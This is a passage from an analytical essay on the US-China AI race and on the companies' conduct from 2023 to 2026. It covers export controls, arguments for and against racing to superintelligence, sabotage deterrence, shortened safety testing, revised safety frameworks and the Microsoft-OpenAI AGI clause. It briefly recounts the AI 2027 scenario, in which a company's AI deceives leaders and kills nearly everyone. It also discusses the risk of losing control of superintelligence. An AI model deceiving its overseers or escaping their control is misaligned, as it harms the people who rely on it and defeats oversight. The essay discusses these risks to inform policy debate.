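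The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes ordinary AI hardware as "super intelligence" chips and servers. The phrase appears to be the administration's new name for AI in general, so its use in the title is not necessarily a sign that the government now expected superintelligence soon. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used it the same way that month when he described a new dialogue with China about AI risks.

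The rule's timing is better explained by a scandal the week before, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department issued it.

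Bessent had said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Yet the day after the rule took effect, he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. In public he discussed the stakes and America's lead, but not when superintelligence might arrive. A government that expected it within two years would probably not have approved selling more than 800,000 powerful chips to its main rival.

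People outside the government were more explicit about timing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, traces the dispute over controls to different beliefs about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and many others who want strict controls think it may be months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage, so they want the United States to use its lead in computing power now. Huang and his allies expect ordinary, gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips.

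### Effects on Chinese developers

In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Its sources also say that another company, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026, and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

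Z.AI's model was also delayed because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI found a partial substitute for size, and in November it released a 750-billion-parameter model that it said could match models about three or four times as large. In August, nearly four years after the first controls, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

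Rhodium Group estimates how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese companies under two policies.

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the United States a larger advantage in every column, but by 2030 China's own chip factories matter even more. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 has good reason to care most about the first column, while someone who expects it in 2035 should worry more about whether the controls will speed up Chinese chip-making.

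### The case for a national race

Some Americans wanted the government to speed up AI progress at home as well as slow rivals with export controls. The best-known argument for speeding up is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added roughly another factor of three each year. He thought it plausible that, if these trends continued, AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence.

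He expected superintelligence to be decisive in war, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thought China could still build it first by stealing American models or by building power stations faster. He therefore wanted AI companies to tighten their security, and he predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that a large lead would make the United States safer, because it could use some of that lead to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this in part, since the leader in its model can take more safety precautions when its rival is far behind.

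In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

### The case against it

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses Aschenbrenner's premise to argue against him, describing three dangers that grow with the advantage superintelligence would bring. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, those countries have a strong reason to attack before it is ready. A system that powerful would also be hard for its makers to control. If they did control it, the people in charge might be able to overpower voters and courts at home.

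Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. Which of the two applies depends largely on how dangerous the race is.

For example, suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 1 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 0.6, and losing the race or losing control of the AI is worth 0. Let r be the chance that the winner loses control, and p the chance that the rival holds back. A country that races wins for certain if its rival holds back and half the time if it doesn't. Holding back is then rational when

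0.6p > (1 − r)(1 + p)/2.

If r is 20%, racing is better however much the two countries trust each other. If r is 50%, holding back is better only if each country is at least 71% sure that the other will hold back too, and if r is 70%, 33% is enough. Officials who think the technology is fairly safe will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

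*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else, since spies, for instance, might quickly copy its work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would care about a safety agreement once it was ahead. They point out that the Trump administration had announced a goal of global AI dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

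*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed is bad in itself. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, confusing period before AGI, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners, and he expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps's proposal depends on openness as well as speed, and openness would be hard to get from rivals who think the winner takes everything.

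### Whether China was racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The most dangerous fiction*, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and others may be exaggerating because they profit from it. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were in such a race, at least in public. But they warn that China may feel forced to start one if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

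China's plans have focused more on using AI. In August 2025 its government set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its chip policy is better evidence of what it expects, because it required a sacrifice. Rhodium Group describes China as trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will grow. A government that expected AGI in two years would probably buy every good chip it could get.

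Chinese companies have been more openly ambitious than their government. DeepSeek has always said it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. The government was paying attention, since Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs within a month of R1's release. It could also have a secret programme, which official plans would not reveal. But the available evidence suggests that the Chinese state was competing to build a strong AI industry over many years, not racing to reach AGI by a particular date.

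### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, also opposed an American Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they expected China to respond with sabotage, and they proposed to use this threat to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

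1. A country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds and dominates them or fails and loses control.
2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it.
3. They can start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and if necessary attack power stations or data centres openly.
4. Since every country expects this, none of them makes a bid for dominance.

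Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that governments reduce the risk of accidental war by agreeing in advance on how such conflicts would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

The main objection is that nobody would know when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, a training run for superintelligence may be hard to recognise because it looks like any other, and the crucial advance may be an algorithm that satellites can't detect. A country could therefore start a conflict over ordinary business or wait until it was too late, especially if automated AI research made the last steps very fast. Cyberattacks might also do too little damage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, though they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were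 clearly under way.

Sabotage also depends on what leaders expect. Suppose that domination by a rival would do a country 100 units of harm and a war would do 300. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 10% chance of causing a war. Its expected harm is 30 units and its expected benefit is 50 units times the probability that the rival is about to succeed, so it makes sense only if that probability is above 60%. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction therefore won't threaten anyone, while leaders who believe an exaggerated forecast could start a needless war. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can really do.

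### AI 2027 and self-fulfilling forecasts

Forecasters who publish short timelines may help cause the race they fear. Critics said this of AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. American leaders, who fear China, are then tempted to ignore signs that the company's AI is deceiving them. The scenario has one ending in which they race on and the AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and humanity survives.

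Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that making a frightening future seem unavoidable makes it more likely. Kokotajlo replied that his group had worried about this from the start but had published anyway, hoping that people who saw where events were heading would try to change course. In July 2026 the group followed up with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international limits on AI.

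Remarks by Vice President JD Vance gave the critics some support. He said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When an interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. But this argument was common in Washington long before AI 2027, so he may have got it elsewhere.

The actions of governments and companies fit the charge less well. The US-China Commission had called for a Manhattan Project five months before the scenario appeared, and OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion data centre project in January 2025. In the nine months after publication, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and agreed to sell China better chips. It also promised to remove regulations that might slow American companies, but it had begun doing that in January.

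The forecasters' later revisions are another possible test of whether such forecasts affect policy. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, a year later than the scenario's title suggests. By the end of 2025 he did not expect coding to be fully automated until late 2029, and in 2026 he moved the date earlier. If the forecasts had a strong effect on policy, the race should have eased a little when the dates moved later and sped up when they moved earlier. The H200 decision did come while his dates were at their latest, but trade explains it at least as well. And as timelines shortened in 2026, some of the companies that believed them most began asking for a slowdown.

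## Spending, hiring and safety testing at the companies, 2023 to early 2026

Companies' motives are as hard to separate as governments'. But for the years after ChatGPT's release, company accounts, pay offers and published safety rules help to show whether companies acted because they expected a breakthrough or because they were competing for customers as usual.

### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lasting assets, which for AI means mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most. The 2026 plans in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the earlier figures are rounded from the companies' own accounts.

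| Year | Combined capital expenditure | Combined revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | $1,250 billion | 12% |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $1,410 billion | 18% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $1,630 billion | 25% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | | |

From 2023 to 2025, spending grew about 2.7-fold while revenue grew by 30%. Much of that revenue comes from online shopping and advertising, so revenue from cloud computing (renting out computing power) is a fairer comparison. Amazon's and Google's combined cloud revenue grew by only about 50% in the same period, so the companies were building for sales they did not yet have.

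They had good reason to expect those sales. In December 2024, according to Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), OpenAI was complaining that it could hardly find enough computing power for ChatGPT's users. Miller (2026) reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft nearly two years later. Microsoft did cut its 2026 spending plan that October, from $175 billion to $170 billion, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

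Some of this demand depends on customers' own beliefs about future AI, though. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that customers had signed contracts for about $625 billion of services it had not yet delivered, and that OpenAI accounted for roughly 45% of this. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was only about $13 billion, so it could pay for the computing power only if its business grew enormously or investors kept funding it.

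Executives gave different reasons for their spending. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for spare data centres. This argument applies to any fast-growing technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also compared the two risks, but his argument depended on when superintelligence might arrive. In *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025), he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was riskier. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three.

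Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence is late, while building late loses an amount L if it is early. With a probability p that it is early, building early is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p) × $200 billion.

L has to be more than $600 billion if p is 25%, and more than $1.8 trillion if p is 10%. The second figure was nearly Meta's entire market value at the time. Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds only if the prize is very large and the timeline is short. In the earlier patent-race example, a nearer date made slow construction less attractive, but Meta would also need its data centres after the race to run whatever it had built.

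Apple is a useful comparison for Meta because neither had a large cloud business and only Meta's leaders had made superintelligence a goal. In its 2025 financial year Apple had about twice Meta's revenue but spent about $13 billion on long-lasting assets, less than a fifth of Meta's $72 billion. Belief in superintelligence explains at most part of the gap, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose advertisements, and its advertising revenue grew by more than 20% that year.

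Zuckerberg was probably not just trying to please investors. Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other domestic operations through 2028, Fortune reported. Its shares fell 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after it said that its spending would grow notably faster in 2026. Zuckerberg could ignore the fall because he controls most of the votes. A year later, investors were still waiting to see when the spending would pay off, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

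Demand seems enough to explain most of the cloud companies' building. The expected breakthrough matters more for Meta and for OpenAI's huge orders.

### The contest for researchers

Developers have competed for researchers since OpenAI was founded, but a few of Meta's offers in 2025 were worth hundreds of times more per year than the $275,000 OpenAI paid its founding team.

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses.

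*The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, refused a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined Meta in October.

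These sums are less surprising next to Meta's other costs. Deitke's package is worth about $63 million a year, less than 0.1% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025. A researcher who made Meta's computing power 1% more productive would be worth several hundred million dollars a year. Heavy spending on chips therefore partly explains such high pay, whatever the reason for buying the chips.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was adjusting their pay in response. Even so, dozens of its top researchers had left for Meta and Thinking Machines by December, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

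Zuckerberg said that summer that superintelligence was in sight, but Dario Amodei had even shorter timelines and did not match Meta's offers. Amodei said Anthropic would keep its fixed pay levels because it would be unfair for an employee Zuckerberg had picked to earn far more than an equally good colleague. The most obvious difference between the two companies is that Meta was behind and Anthropic was not. A short timeline probably made catching up feel urgent, but Meta's weak position better explains the size of its offers.

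The hiring spree was also brief. By the time of Zuckerberg's September interview, Meta had restructured the new division and frozen hiring there, as Windows Central reported. In October, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs.

### Companies that left the contest

Several start-ups gave up building frontier models because of the rising cost of AI. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. On 7 March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 while using 40% as much computing power for training. Twelve days later Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and soon most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

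Adept, which had raised more than $400 million to build AI that operates other software, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Adept said that if it had kept building its own general models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money. In August the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, returned to Google in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and Character.AI stopped training large models from scratch.

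These exits fit patent-race models, which predict that firms far behind may sensibly stop competing. Inflection's last frontier model was good, so technical weakness was not why the company left. But its chatbot earned little, and scaling laws let everyone estimate how much the next model would cost. Further progress in AI offered opportunities to companies without a profitable business, but it also required them to spend more.

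New competitors also entered as others left. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months, without a product. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Investors apparently still thought that a good enough team could catch up, or that a larger company would buy it. The exits also moved people and technology to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which may have intensified competition among the remaining companies. An advance can therefore reduce the number of competitors and still make the strongest compete harder.

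### Testing times and missing reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

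Some tests are hard to shorten. One person who tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. Former employees also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model rather than the one it released.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that automation had made testing more efficient. Four days later the company gave a technical reason for the change in a new safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said that advances in reasoning had let it improve models with less training and so release them more often. It would therefore rely on automated tests and add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, when it needed more evidence.

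This argument has some merit. If a company releases a model every two months and tests each for six, it has to test three models at once, and many of them will differ only slightly from one it has already tested. But OpenAI chose to release each improvement so quickly, and nothing about reasoning models forced it to. Competition explains that choice better than an approaching breakthrough does, since a company that only wanted to reach AGI first could have kept its intermediate models unreleased.

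The same pressure may explain why some companies published their test results late. Developers usually describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card or model card.

| Model | Release | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later |

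Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that the first release was experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate report. A late report does not prove that a company skipped tests, but it means customers began using the model before outsiders could judge its testing. Competition did not make such delays unavoidable, since Anthropic was competing for the same customers and published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the day it released the model in February 2025.

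### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best models on many tests. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December because of competitors. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model further. Their reported concern was product quality, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety tests.

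Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied that the code red was the reason for the release date, though she said the extra resources had helped. She says in Kahn (2025), *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, that OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months and releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. Selected customers had already used the model for several weeks, which suggests it was nearly finished before Altman's memo. OpenAI could hardly have built it in response to Gemini 3, but it could have moved the launch by a week or two.

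Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo also delayed work on advertising and on autonomous AI agents. Agents that can work alone for long periods are an important step towards automated AI research, so a company that thought the race to automate research was nearly over would be unlikely to put them aside for a better chatbot. OpenAI was mainly protecting a product with 800 million weekly users, and the company needed to keep growing to raise more money.

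Chen said this code red was not OpenAI's first, and that the company declared one whenever it wanted staff to focus on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)). By the time GPT-5.2 came out, Altman thought Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

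### Safety frameworks and their clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first major safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies promised to hold back models that were too dangerous for the available safeguards. In later versions, they wrote more about what they would do if their rivals were less careful.

| Framework | If a model is too dangerous for its safeguards | If rivals are less careful |
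|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause development and release | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Withhold it, and stop development at the highest level of risk | No special rule |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Neither train nor release it | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent ones |
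| OpenAI, April 2025 | Withhold it, and halt development at the highest level until safeguards exist | May adjust safeguards under certain conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to stop | Delays only in certain competitive situations |

A clause in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company change its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk in this version.

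The case for the clause is that some safeguards achieve little if they cover only one company. If a criminal can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusal to help may not protect anyone. But this argument works much less well for AI that acts against its makers' wishes, because every such system is a separate danger. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster by itself, and OpenAI's has an independent 2% chance. Together the chance is

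1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%.

OpenAI's model adds 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 2 points it would add without the rival's model. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most adjustments in such a case. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it may be losing customers to that rival at the time.

Requiring OpenAI to stay safer than its rival limits the damage less than it seems to, because the least careful developer then sets the minimum standard for everyone who adopts the same rule. The clause is still better than silently dropping the safeguards, since OpenAI must at least say what it is doing.

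Anthropic went further in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy had committed it to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The company argues that this is a collective action problem, because if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

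An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If one competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but might not delay.

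None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait in a close race with one careless rival. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that, under full information, a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, and the policy comes close to making this a rule. The second promise resembles the conditional cooperation in Han and colleagues' model but is harder to trigger, because it requires good evidence about every competitor. The July 2026 version of the policy kept an appendix on competitors.

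In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the revision as a breach of trust because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers public goals. The revision also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and that an outside reviewer assess any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model.

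Anthropic changed the wording of its promise to pause as the dangerous models came nearer. In 2023 the promise barely constrained the company, because it concerned systems that did not yet exist. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones continue, had not arisen, but said it was likely enough to prepare for. This is better evidence of an expected advance changing behaviour than anything in the record on spending, because Anthropic changed its rules before it had to obey or break them. Competition also mattered, since Anthropic would have had less reason to give up its promise if it had expected to reach highly capable AI alone.

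On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the requirements for its next security level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic said that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers the level was meant to address. That may be correct, but a company that has just finished a valuable model is not the best judge of whether its own rules are too strict.

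Some revisions to the companies' safety rules were meant to make testing more thorough or added new restrictions. In 2024 Anthropic changed its testing schedule from every three months to every six, unless a model's effective computing power grew fourfold sooner, because the old schedule had led staff to test often rather than thoroughly. OpenAI's 2025 framework made AI self-improvement a separate category and required the company to halt development once AI could fully automate AI research, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The expectation that AI would automate research evidently led to stricter rules in some areas, but also made it harder for a company to keep rules that bound it alone.

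### Whether safety investment grew

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* later reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The prospect of superintelligence within a decade had led OpenAI to make the promise, but by Leike's account ordinary product competition helped to keep the company from fulfilling it.

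Safety investment still grew in some measurable ways. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added filters to detect help with biological and chemical weapons. In research published that January, an early version of these filters raised the cost of running a model by about 24%. Published safety reports also became longer, from about 60 pages for GPT-4 to about 120 for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the additional tests took work to run.

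The clearest figure comes from after this period. In August 2026 OpenAI required continuous monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring therefore uses about one sixth of a monitored run's total computing power. This amount grows with the size of the run, so OpenAI could spend more on this safeguard even if its interest in safety did not increase.

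None of this shows that safety work grew as fast as the rest of the business. The four largest companies plan to spend almost five times as much on long-lasting assets in 2026 as in 2023. If AI developers' total costs grew at a similar rate, safety investment would have had to grow almost fivefold to keep its share. The developers do not publish figures that would show whether it did. Safety staffing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

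## Partnerships and coalitions built around an expected breakthrough, 2018 to 2026

Safety frameworks set rules for individual companies, but AI developers and governments have also made agreements with one another. A few of these explicitly depended on when AGI would arrive. Some alliances help their members win by giving them money, chips or customers, while others make it easier for members to hold back.

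### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but its example of a typical trigger was a project more likely than not to succeed within two years.

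The trigger would be hard to apply. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will build them. OpenAI would also have to know a rival's secret results and judge the values of a company it competes with for customers.

The promise also leaves unclear what counts as success. If it means building AGI at all, several developers could pass the threshold together, and each would have to help the others. If it means building AGI first, only one can pass. For example, if there is a 90% chance that some developer will succeed within two years, three evenly matched companies each have a 30% chance of being first, and none passes the threshold. The promise would then apply only once one company was well ahead, but in Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model, safety suffers most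 when the race is close.

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. According to press reports, the board that had just fired Altman asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. The board was looking for a new chief executive, so its approach to Amodei is not evidence that it thought Anthropic was close to AGI.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had still cited the promise as one way it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides the company, left it out. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter, but it sets no condition that would trigger this cooperation and does not commit OpenAI to give way to anyone. Desmarais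 (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, though, so the company seems to have stopped relying on the promise without formally withdrawing it.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) summarises a report that Altman told employees in October about several ways the AI race could end. In one, which he credited to Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge or channel their work through an international consortium. Altman preferred an international inspection agency, and reportedly added that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to competitors.

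Besides the commercial argument against the promise, there is a respectable one about power. If every company helped the leader, nobody would have to cut corners to win, but the winner would also have no rivals to keep it in check. Altman and Brockman defend competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power.

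### Microsoft's licence until AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. The contract became public during Musk's lawsuit, and according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. Microsoft would then keep its rights to older models but have no rights to the AGI.

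Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little. In internal emails from early 2018 described by GeekWire, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no immediate breakthrough in AGI. The company was worried about Google's lead.

Both companies had more at stake by 2023, when they agreed on $100 billion in profits as the test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that this was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The test protected Microsoft, which would lose access to OpenAI's technology only when OpenAI was able to pay it. California Insider reports that Microsoft's target was $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, and that the target would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it doubles in less than four years. If the AGI threshold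 rose with it, OpenAI could have moved further from meeting the contract's definition of AGI even as its technology improved.

WIRED reported in June 2025 that the older definition still applied alongside the financial one. OpenAI's board could declare AGI under the Charter's definition by itself, but it needed Microsoft's agreement to claim that it had passed the profit test. The companies then rewrote these terms twice, and OpenAI announced the changes in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

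| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has built AGI | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement for the profit test | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel confirms it | No longer affects payments |
| Microsoft's licence to models | Excludes AGI | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until AGI | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
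| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |

Even after October 2025, OpenAI stood to gain much from a confirmed declaration of AGI. It reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would have been roughly $2.6 billion in 2025. Microsoft would have lost this income, its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, an outside panel suited both better than letting either decide alone.

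### How a nearer date changed the bargaining

Suppose that Microsoft's licence has five years left, and that there is a constant chance h per year that a declaration of AGI will end it early. Microsoft can then expect to keep the licence for

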